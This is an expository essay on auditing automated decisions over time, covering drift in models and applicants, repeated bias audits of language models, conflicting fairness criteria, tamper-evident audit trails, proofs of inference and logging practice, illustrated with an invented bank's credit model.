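Whether the bank did anything wrong depends partly on P(*Y* | *X*). Before the closure, many people new to a job may have had unsteady careers. Afterwards, many are reliable workers who lost their previous job through no fault of their own. If 80 percent of people new to a job used to repay and 92 percent would now, the model is refusing people because of a pattern that has weakened. Approval counts cannot show this, because the bank would approve and refuse the same people if the pattern had held. The bank needs repayment records, which take years to build up and cover only the people it accepted. For group B applicants with new jobs, that means the 104 who got a loan in the second year.

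The system can also help change the world around it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users adapt to a system's outputs, that this feedback can amplify a bias, and that people find uses its makers never planned. Applicants who learn that two years in a job improves their chances may wait before applying. The bank would then see fewer applicants with new jobs, and its figures would improve even though it treats those applicants no better.

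### A different system under the same name

A bank can replace *f* with a new function *f*′ in several ways. It can retrain the model on newer cases or let it keep learning from each day's decisions, which engineers call continual learning. If it uses a language model, it can also rewrite the standing instructions that accompany each application or connect the model to a new tool, such as a search engine. The decisions of such a system can change with either its parameters θ or the instructions, tools, filters and settings *s* around them, so one could write it as *f*(*x*; θ, *s*).

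Much of *s* may be outside the bank's control if another company runs the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gives two examples from providers' own documentation. Anthropic returned its model Fable 5 to service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged parameters. OpenAI tells customers that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model.

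If the bank has kept the old version of its system, it can separate a change in the system from a change in the applicants. It runs this year's applications through last year's version and splits the movement in a group's approval rate into two parts:

change = Σ [P′(*x* | *g*) − P(*x* | *g*)] × *f*(*x*) + Σ P′(*x* | *g*) × [*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)]

The left-hand sum is the change in approvals that would have occurred if only the applicants had changed, and the right-hand sum is the change the new version added. Suppose the bank in the example had also retrained its model, so that it now approves 25 percent of people with new jobs. Group B would have 466 approvals in the second year, 74 fewer than in the first. The change in applicants accounts for a loss of 100 and the retraining for a gain of 26. A regulator who saw only the total might blame the retraining for the fall, even though the retraining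 made it smaller. The same calculation would help the court in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, where approvals of black applicants fell steadily and nobody said whether the algorithm had changed.

In *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Bruce Long argues that a deep-learning system cannot serve its purpose without becoming harder to understand, because the adaptability that makes it useful also makes it opaque. He calls this adaptability "plasticity", meaning a network's tendency to move away from its starting conditions as training goes on and to form its own rules for the data. Each round of training reworks rules that earlier rounds have already made hard to read. Engineers can copy out the contents of the computer's memory and step through the code line by line, but they have to guess at the trained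 rules, for instance by giving an image recogniser blank pictures and seeing what comes out.

This is a fair account of training, but it fits some deployed systems much better than others. Long writes of networks that "drift" into configurations nobody can analyse. A recommendation system that updates itself every day on its users' clicks could do that between two reviews. Many other networks stop learning when they go into service, and their parameters stay fixed until the next release. A hospital's scan reader may be opaque in its third year, but no more opaque than it was in its first. For these systems, Long's argument explains why each release is hard to read, and why what a reviewer learned about the last release may not carry over. It does not explain changes in behaviour between releases, which are more likely to come from the applicants or from *s*.

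Long also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when deep learning fails, its users have no idea whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment. That seems too pessimistic for a bank with good records, which can tell a change in the applicants from a change in the system without understanding the network. The bank may still not know why the new version treats people differently.

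### Repeating one audit over thirteen months

Researchers noticed early on that a language model could change while keeping the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and again in June 2023. Facchini reports that they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models. Facchini examines what such changes mean for someone who already relies on an earlier test result, a question the three researchers did not ask.

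Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, tested how language models treat start-up founders. The prompt told each model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, described a young company with an AI language-learning tool, and gave the founder's name, pronoun and university, which were the only details that varied. The model had to reply with one line stating whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, making 5,400 calls per run.

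Facchini tested four models in the first wave, on 14 September 2025. Exactly a year later, he tested the only one still available under its old name, the successors of all four, and a model from Anthropic. The third wave, on 18 and 19 October 2026, tested six models on six different pitches, from logistics software to second-hand children's clothes. The three waves totalled 248,400 calls. The first two used byte-for-byte identical prompts. In the notation above, this held the applicants constant, so any change in the results had to come from *f*, apart from the random variation between calls to a language model.

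The largest effect was a premium for elite education. Facchini measures it with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average amounts for elite-educated founders and other founders, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Provider | Model in September 2025 | Premium (*d*) | What became of the model | Successor in September 2026 | Premium (*d*) |
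|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | Still available a year later, with a premium of 0.37; shutdown set for January 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | Its host withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.23 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | Mistral Large (December 2025) | 0.51 |

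GPT-4.1 is the most informative case because the same dated version was requested in both waves. Its premium for elite founders fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. A joint test of nine effects, covering education, gender, origin and country of university, indicated that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. A premium for French names, 0.30 in 2025, had disappeared a year later, but neither that change nor the drop in the education premium is statistically significant under the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the units of analysis and corrects for the number of comparisons. Five weeks later, the education premium was 0.38, almost unchanged.

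Elite founders did better in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch. In the third wave, the elite premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. But the premium's form could change from one model to its successor. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only 9,403 euros more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a marked improvement.

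Facchini cites a similar case outside AI, a 2021 study by Mejia and Parker of ride-sharing platforms after the companies changed what drivers see of a request. Earlier researchers had found discrimination when drivers accepted requests. Mejia and Parker found that it was gone at that stage but appeared in cancellations after acceptance. A reviewer who repeats last year's measurement exactly can compare the two years, but may miss a bias that has moved to another stage.

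An effect size can also rise when the gap in money does not. For Mistral, *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in the table, but elite founders' advantage in euros was slightly smaller with the new model (19,691 instead of 24,084), and Facchini could not distinguish the two gaps statistically. *d* rose because it divides the gap by the standard deviation, which fell from 106,000 euros to 39,000 with the new model.

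### When audit evidence expires

Facchini also coded 43 passages containing promises about changing and retiring models, taken from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The promised notice before a generally available model is retired ranges from none at Google to 60 days at Anthropic and six months at OpenAI and Mistral. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for the models in the study instead of the six in their policies, although OpenAI's policy permits less for safety or compliance reasons. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay unchanged. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

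Customers may not notice when a provider replaces a model. On 8 October 2026, Google stated in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, and the model's responses did not indicate the switch. Facchini calls this kind of replacement "product drift", and uses "version drift" for when the provider keeps the model but serves it differently.

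Facchini uses these findings to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring", which depends on what the measured property belongs to and who controls changes to the model. A bias may belong to a single model or to a whole class of models that learned from similar data. Control may lie with the deployer, which has to answer for the decisions, or with a third-party provider. Facchini focuses on the case where the whole class shares the bias and a provider controls the model. The bias then persists from one model to the next, but an audit of one model stops being evidence as soon as the provider changes that model, and neither the deployer nor the regulator can tell from the audit or the model's responses when this happens. The deployer therefore has to defend the current model with an audit of one that may no longer exist. A bank that runs an openly available model on its own machines does not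 have this problem, because it decides when to change the model.

Facchini proposes auditing successive models as a class, identifying the model version in every response, and repeating an audit whenever the provider announces a change.

The study supports the claim about expiry better than the claim about persistence. Within nine months, three of the four models were no longer available on the service Facchini used, and that finding doesn't depend on statistics. But Facchini chose the education premium as a test case partly because it was large and present in every model, so its survival is not very surprising. The French-name premium, if it was real, did not persist in GPT-4.1 itself. A fund would have learned from a class audit that elite founders have an advantage, but not how large it is, since *d* ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in the runs on one pitch.

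Facchini acknowledges further limits. Hypotheses 1 to 3, behind the first two studies, took their present form only after the first two waves, so those results are consistent with the theory but do not independently confirm it. Only the direction of the fourth hypothesis, about the different pitches, was written down before its data came in. The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is unknown. In 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model had answered, so OpenAI could have changed how it served the model or replaced it without notice. The finding is only that the same name returned different results. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the comparison between old and new models also spans a year, so it mixes the effect of changing models with the effect of time.

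Ordinary instability may explain many of the differences. Facchini repeated each model only once. The education premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks for no known reason, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second half of a single run. A bank that audits its model once and finds a premium of 0.27 therefore has little reason to trust the second decimal, even on the day of the audit. A single coder analysed the documents with help from Claude, which is made by one of the six firms. All of this concerns one invented task, and Facchini does not claim that the education premium is unfair.

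### Fairness criteria that come apart

A regulator can reach a different verdict in the second year even if the system and the regulator's principles stay the same, because fairness can be measured in several ways that do not always give the same result. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. An auditing tool called AVOIR later confirmed both claims, which were compatible because each side had used a different definition of fairness.

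The arithmetic shows why this can happen. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of people who do reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. Among *N* people, the tool correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives

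FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6, and 500 of the 1,000 people it assesses reoffend, so the base rate *p* is 0.5. The tool flags 300 of those 500, along with 75 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 75 out of 500, or 0.15. If the group gains another 1,000 people, none of whom reoffend or are flagged, the base rate falls to 0.25. The tool flags the same 375 people and is still correct for 80 percent of them, but the false positive rate falls to 75 out of 1,500, or 0.05.

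Suppose that two groups both start with a base rate of 0.5 and that the tool has the same PPV and TPR for each. It meets all of these criteria at the first review. By the second, the base rate in one group has fallen to 0.25. If the PPV and TPR hold steady, people who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the other group as in the changed one. If the error rates hold steady instead, with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.15 in both groups, the PPV in the changed group drops from 0.8 to about 0.57, so a flag there is much weaker evidence that someone will reoffend. Retuning cannot keep the PPV, TPR and FPR all equal across the groups while the base rates differ, unless the tool produces no false positives or flags nobody who would reoffend.

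Somebody therefore has to decide which error matters most. A defendant who would never have reoffended has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who must act on a flag will want to know how often flags are right. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that without a clear specification, auditors can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data. Repeated reviews add the risk that the organisation under review picks its criterion after seeing the results. If the regulator fixes the criterion in advance, the organisation cannot pass on calibration one year and on false positives the next.

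### Predictable rules and imperfect norms

People may also come to regard an accepted practice as unfair, and they disagree about how readily a system should change in response. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want systems to be predictable, as precedent makes courts predictable, and this is a reason to change slowly. For example, someone who stays in a dull job for two years to qualify for a mortgage has a real complaint if the bank changes its test in the twenty-third month.

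*Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), by Christopher Santos-Lang, who has designed computer systems for government and industry, contains some of the premises of an argument that summaries of machine ethics tend to attribute to him. In their version, he favours machine learning because the norms of any age must be free to change, which is not quite what he argues in the paper. He sorts machines by how they evaluate options. "Institutional" machines apply fixed rules and produce consistent output, "negotiator" machines learn by switching to whatever has worked best so far, "gadfly" machines generate unpredictable alternatives, and "relational" machines favour their closest connections in a network. Santos-Lang also examined eight religious texts, including the Tanakh, the Analects and the Quran, and reports that each contains the same six teachings, among them that "inherited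 norms are likely imperfect" and that pursuing measurable reward tends to backfire.

Santos-Lang concludes that societies need all four kinds of evaluation, and that designers should model software on diverse teams capable of lasting disagreement rather than on one successful individual. According to the abstract of his chapter *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics*, these approaches spread the mixture of evaluation kinds across individuals instead of building it into each one. A frozen credit model is close to what he calls an institutional machine. Borrowers can rely on it, but it keeps applying the norms of the year the bank built it.

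His evidence for the larger thesis is thin. The societies that survived may all have contained these four types of people without needing them. His own example also shows that a machine can learn without its norms changing. He describes a trading program that alters its rules at random, tests the altered version in simulated trades, and keeps it if it would have earned more. Its goal remains profit however much the rules change. A bank that retrains its credit model every month on repayment data is in much the same position. The model will pick up new patterns in who repays, but it will not learn that the public now thinks it wrong to count a childhood address against someone. A person has to notice that and change the data or the objective.

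Long suggests a more direct approach, building ethical goals into the loss that guides training. He would draw them from virtue ethics or the ethics of care, whose graded judgements he expects to suit a network better than rigid rules. He presents this as an idea worth testing. The network would then learn the norm itself, but only the version its makers held at the time. If they changed their minds, they would have to retrain it.

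Predictability and change conflict less if a system changes only at reviews. Courts follow a precedent until a higher court publicly overrules it and gives reasons. A bank could likewise keep its model fixed between reviews and announce the date of any change in advance, so that applicants know which rules they face. Santos-Lang might still object to who decides on the change. He believes that computer systems lack diversity because the people who commission them are mostly natural negotiators, who want control and uniform standards, and a review board of the same people would not correct that.

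When a norm changes, reviewers also have to decide which standard applies to old decisions. A bank can defend a refusal that met the rules in force at the time. But if it keeps the system running after the rules change, it has to justify that continued use under the new rules. A reviewer therefore needs to score the same decisions against both standards. If the regulator of the invented bank raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 after the second review, the first year's ratio of 0.90 would still pass for that year, but the bank could not go on lending in the same way. The second year's 0.73 fails under either threshold.

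## Records that let a past decision be reconstructed

Reviewers can judge an old decision by a new standard only if someone kept enough records of it. Suppose a regulator asks about a mortgage that a bank refused two years ago, when its network scored the applicant at 0.47 against a cut-off of 0.50. The bank has retrained the network twice, and the loan officer who sent the refusal letter no longer remembers the case. The regulator would need several kinds of record to reconstruct the refusal.

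| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Input, in the form the model received | The form may give an income in pounds while the model received 0.6, and a mistake could have crept in between |
| Output | The score of 0.47 as well as the refusal, since 0.47 and 0.05 are very different refusals |
| Exact model version | A copy of the parameters, because a name can stay the same while the system behind it changes |
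| Prompt and settings | The cut-off or, for a language model, its standing instructions, the documents it looked up and the settings for random choice |
| Data lineage | Which version of which dataset trained the model, and where the data came from |
| Release approval | Who authorised this version, for what use and on what test results |
| The human's part | What the loan officer saw, whether she changed anything and how long she took |

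An engineer can rerun the model from the stored input, parameters and settings, but the human steps in a loan decision cannot be repeated this way. Unless the bank made a record at the time, it cannot later establish that someone approved the loan or that a loan officer spent only a few seconds on the file.

### Flight recorders and Kroll's principle

The idea of keeping such records comes partly from aviation. Flight data recorders arrived in larger aircraft in 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records what the robot senses and its relevant internal states. They considered such a recorder essential for establishing accountability after an accident. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the proposal to AI systems such as automated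 driving, where the recorder would also store what the human operator did.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Every recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, which gives a forum somebody to question. But an operational record only has to include the time and some bookkeeping. The sensor readings, motor commands and "robot decision code and reason" are all optional, so a recorder could meet the standard and still be nearly useless to an investigator.

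These recorders also overwrite their oldest entries when the storage is full. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is enough for a crash, because people know about it immediately. An applicant refused by a bank may take a year to suspect that something was wrong, so the bank has to keep records of every decision for much longer.

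*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents around the world describe traceability, and derives software requirements from them. Kroll's principle covers how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why the system behaves as it does, so a recording alone is not enough. Technical standards define traceability differently. Azarang cites an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which relationships can be established between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. A technical report defines it as the degree to which each element of a software product establishes its reason for existing, which a well-kept log could easily fail to show even if it met the first definition.

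### An audit trail for a bank chatbot

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records technical events and human approvals together in chronological order. They illustrate it with BankGPT, an invented assistant that answers customers' mortgage questions while loan officers keep formal authority over lending. Months after its launch, a customer follows its guidance and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit her income and risk profile. The bank has to find out whether the assistant was working within its intended scope.

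Before the bank is involved, the company that trained the underlying language model would record the sources and licences of its training text, how it filtered the text, the training configuration, and who approved the release. The company may not want to share all of this, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it publish signed pointers to entries in its own log, with a few harmless details such as version numbers. An auditor could then check the connection without seeing the contents.

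When the bank selects the model, it records the exact release, any licence restrictions, the intended and excluded uses, and who at the bank owns the project. It then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. The records link that training run to a particular version of the transcripts and to the risk committee's approval of them. They also include the test results and what the tests covered. Someone investigating the complaint would want to know whether anyone had tested the advice on customers with incomes like the complainant's.

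At deployment, the bank records which version served which customers, with what prompt templates and settings, and who had the power to withdraw it. If the committee had approved a pilot for a few customers and an engineer later opened the assistant to everybody, these records would show whether the customer belonged to the approved group. Once the assistant is running, the bank adds the results of regular checks, any incidents, and how staff responded.

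Managers make their own entries. An approval authorises something, a waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, and an attestation states that a requirement, such as a complete evaluation, has been met. Each entry records a decision owner, a reason and a scope. A sector could also adopt a stricter profile that requires an approval entry before any deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues also discuss a hospital assistant that drafts notes after patients' visits. When follow-up for abnormal test results is late, investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. This rate is useful evidence about how clinicians reviewed the drafts, though a clinician who accepts a draft unchanged may have read it carefully or not at all.

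The proposal is more of a design than a tested method. It includes a small Python library that attaches to common training and serving software, and it describes how the library would help in two invented cases. It leaves to later research how auditors would use such trails and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour. According to the proposal, staff in the BankGPT case would no longer have to piece together versions and approvals from memory, but they would still need interviews and further analysis to learn why the customer received bad advice.

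### Making tampering detectable

A bank under investigation has a motive to improve its records. To make changes detectable, the trail uses a hash function *H*, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives it too. Each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous entry's hash:

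*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record(*i*))

In a toy version, each record stands for a three-digit number, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record's number and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 7. If entry 1 has the number 412, its hash is 31 × 7 + 412 = 629. If entry 2 has the number 305, the sum is 31 × 629 + 305 = 19,804, so its hash is 804. If somebody then changes entry 2 from "no approval on file" to "approval on file", its number changes from 305 to 306.

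| Entry | Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committee approves BankGPT for 5 percent of customers | 412 | 629 | 629 |
| 2 | Engineer opens BankGPT to all customers, no approval on file | 305, then 306 | 804 | 805 |
| 3 | BankGPT advises the customer who later complains | 877 | 801 | 832 |

The edit changes the hash of entry 2 and every hash after it. If the editor changed only the text and left the old hashes, anyone who recalculated the chain would find a mismatch at entry 2. The library of Ojewale and colleagues chains its entries this way using SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. The draft robot standard of Winfield and colleagues instead uses a non-cryptographic checksum on each record, which catches accidental damage but gives little protection against someone who edits a record and recomputes its checksum.

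However, the bank holds the whole file. It can change entry 2, recalculate all the later hashes, and hand over a consistent chain that ends in 832. It can also delete entry 3, since a chain that stops at 804 is just as consistent. An investigator can detect either change only if somebody outside the bank wrote down 801 at the time. Ojewale and colleagues claim that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, which is too strong for a file that the bank alone controls. They do mention the remedy of lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. The regulator could also hold the latest hash, a 256-bit number that would reveal practically nothing about the bank's customers.

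A bank that deposits its latest hash every evening can still rewrite that day's entries before the deposit. If it records a false approval to begin with, the hash chain will preserve it.

### Proving which model ran

The entry "version 14 gave 0.47" is only the bank's own statement. If an outside company runs the model, the bank may not know whether the entry is true, because the company could have substituted a smaller or cheaper model. Cryptographic methods can partly solve this problem without requiring the company to reveal its model.

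The company first publishes a commitment, which is a short value computed from the model's parameters and a secret random number. The commitment does not reveal the parameters, but the company cannot later claim that it belongs to a different model. For each output, the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced that output from the given input and discloses nothing else about the model.

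Roughly, the company lists all the intermediate numbers in the computation, commits to the list, and converts the claim that each number follows correctly from earlier ones into a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if a verifier picks a point at random from around 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false claim will almost certainly fail there. The verifier therefore doesn't need to repeat the computation. Zero-knowledge versions add random numbers to mask whatever the checks would otherwise reveal.

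These proofs used to be extremely slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. This comparison overstates the improvement because the newer system's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends the system for auditors and openly available models.

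Other designs make different trade-offs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds to produce and check but disclose some of the model's weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves separate parts of each layer and keeps each proof under 4 kilobytes, but it reports times for one kind of part only in layers 64 to 768 numbers wide. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking a random sample of the computation, which lets a company keep its normal serving software.

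| System | Model in the test | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024), as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Anthropic's FlashProve (2026), as Solberg reports it | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
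| Solberg | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
| Song | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | Intended, but the mathematical proof for this version is unfinished |

The rows do not form a ranking because the hardware and tasks differ. By default, for example, FlashProve checks one token per proof, whereas Solberg checks the whole reply. At public prices, Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. That seems affordable for a mortgage decision, even though making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

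Exact proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, so the company must serve a converted version of its model. In Solberg's test, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. A bank that had audited the original model could not assume that the audit covered the converted one.

Song avoids the conversion by checking the original arithmetic within a margin for rounding. It checks only a random sample, and its guarantee applies only when the bad share of the computation reaches a chosen threshold, which is one half by default. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random checks will all miss it with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even a cheat who could try 2⁶⁴ times would almost certainly fail. But a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That is tolerable for a customer who wants to know whether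 he is getting the model he paid for, but a mortgage recommendation may depend on the single word "refuse", and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Because 512 tokens are a tiny sample of a training run, a court that wants to know whether the bank's training data included childhood addresses will still depend mostly on ordinary records.

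In long-term review, commitments may be most useful for checking whether an audit covered the model that made a later decision. An auditor could print the commitment in the audit report. If a later decision came with a proof tied to a different commitment, the bank would know that the audit concerned another model. Facchini found that deployers often cannot tell this today.

### What developers actually log

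In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues checked whether developers keep records that would help an auditor. They selected 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used software libraries for purposes such as fairness, privacy or explainability. They found 2,937 relevant instructions that write to a log, and classified a random sample of 340.

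About 73 percent recorded no metric and mostly produced debugging messages or general information. Another 14 percent recorded training settings, 5 percent recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 4 percent recorded model weights. The researchers found no logging of fairness, privacy or explainability metrics. These projects had installed tools for such purposes, so the average project may well do worse.

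The researchers also emailed 2,735 contributors, of whom 22 replied. All but one agreed that logging fairness metrics is vital for auditing. When asked what they consider, document or log in their own work, 20 respondents named conventional performance measures, and nobody named measures of individual fairness, which test whether a system treats similar people similarly. One respondent explained that "the top-down commitment is missing". Because the response rate was only 0.8 percent, these answers illustrate the problem but cannot establish how common it is.

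The findings are limited evidence of poor record-keeping. One credit-risk project calculated fairness metrics and saved them in a separate file, which Foalem and colleagues did not count as logging. That file would satisfy an auditor if it still existed two years later. Public projects on GitHub may also differ from the systems of a bank, which has a regulator and, in some places, a legal duty to keep logs. The study looked for metrics, so it provides little evidence about whether anybody recorded approvals or the exact version in use.

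### What good records still miss

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to calculated probabilities. Suppose it gives "suitable" a probability of 0.6 and "unsuitable" 0.4, and the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. The result is "suitable" if the number is below 0.6 and "unsuitable" otherwise. To reproduce the answer, reviewers therefore need either the numbers drawn or the seed, the starting number from which the software generated them.

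Even with the seed, a reviewer may not be able to reproduce the original answer, because computers round as they go and the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Solberg notes that results can change with the software routine, the order of operations and the number of requests the machine handles together. Once a single token changes, all the later ones can change too. A reviewer without the seed could ask the same question 100 times and find that the model recommends the unsuitable mortgage in, say, three of them. The reviewer would then know that the bad advice was possible, but would need the stored conversation to confirm that the customer received it.

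The bank may not control the records it needs. If the provider deletes its logs or goes out of business, a signed pointer to those records no longer works. The bank can keep its own copies of prompts, replies and version identifiers, but it can't keep a copy of a rented model.

Records of decisions about people also contain a lot of personal information, which data-protection law may require an organisation to delete. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and keeping the full text in a more restricted store. The bank could then delete an application without breaking the chain. A plain hash of a short fact such as a birth date gives little protection, because a computer can hash all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in well under a second. The bank should therefore add a secret random number before hashing and delete that number along with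 the application. Afterwards the chain still shows that a record existed, but nobody can reconstruct the decision, which matters if the applicant can still complain. Ojewale and colleagues also worry that logs could be used to surveil workers and users, and want access to the logs to be recorded too.

Storage is manageable if the bank stores the right things. A million conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each would fill about 3.7 terabytes a year, which a large bank can afford. The intermediate numbers would take far more space. For one 16,384-token sequence, Solberg's proof handles about 600 billion of them, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. It makes far more sense to keep the model and the input, and to recompute the rest when somebody asks. Searching millions of entries is harder, and Ojewale and colleagues think this will require software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

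Selective recording is the hardest of these problems to solve with cryptography. A hash chain protects existing entries, but it doesn't show when an engineer decided not to create one. An auditor has to compare the trail with something the engineer didn't control. If the bank posted 4,120 refusal letters and its trail contains 4,093 refusals, 27 are missing. The provider's invoices could similarly be used to check the number of requests. These comparisons can't reveal a concern that a manager mentioned in conversation and nobody wrote down.

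### A trace and a reason

Suppose the bank avoided all these problems. It has the refused application, the parameters of version 14, the risk manager's recorded reasons for raising the cut-off, and a cryptographic proof that version 14 gives this application 0.47. The regulator now knows what produced the refusal and who allowed it, but not why the network gave 0.47 rather than 0.55. An engineer can recompute every multiplication behind the score, but the applicant could not dispute a list of multiplications. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails give the order and structure of events without a causal explanation. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit by design, since they show that a model produced an output without revealing how.

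*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further, claiming that if a recorder stores the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that does its ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the governor compares a few actions by criteria that a programmer wrote down, but the internal states of a neural network are numbers that don't by themselves explain a decision. The optional "reason" in the draft standard of Winfield and colleagues raises the same difficulty, because a credit network doesn't produce a reason that could be recorded there. A language model could supply its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer, but that text may not match what the network computed.

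Records of human decisions can at least contain reasons. The risk manager may have written that defaults were rising, and a forum can ask her whether they were. But as Azarang argues, no entry in the record can show whether her reason was good enough. Logging alone therefore cannot satisfy Kroll's principle, at least where he wants to know why a system behaves as it does.

Good records make it possible to look for the missing reason. A bank that kept version 14 of its model can change details in the old application and see how the score moves. If it kept only the score and the signatures, it would have to run this test on its current model, which would show how the bank scores applications now rather than how it scored this one two years ago.

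## Simple models and explanations computed after the decision

A bank that wants to explain its scores could make its decisions with a model simple enough to read, or it could keep its neural network and use a separate program to work out how each input affected the score.

### A points score that a reviewer can recompute

Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default from four yes-or-no questions and refuses anyone who scores 2 or more.

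| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year? | 2 |
| Do debt repayments take more than 40 percent of income? | 1 |
| Less than two years in the current job? | 1 |
| Do savings cover at least six months of repayments? | −1 |

The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − score)) turns the score into a risk. The bank prints the results on the same card:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
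|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

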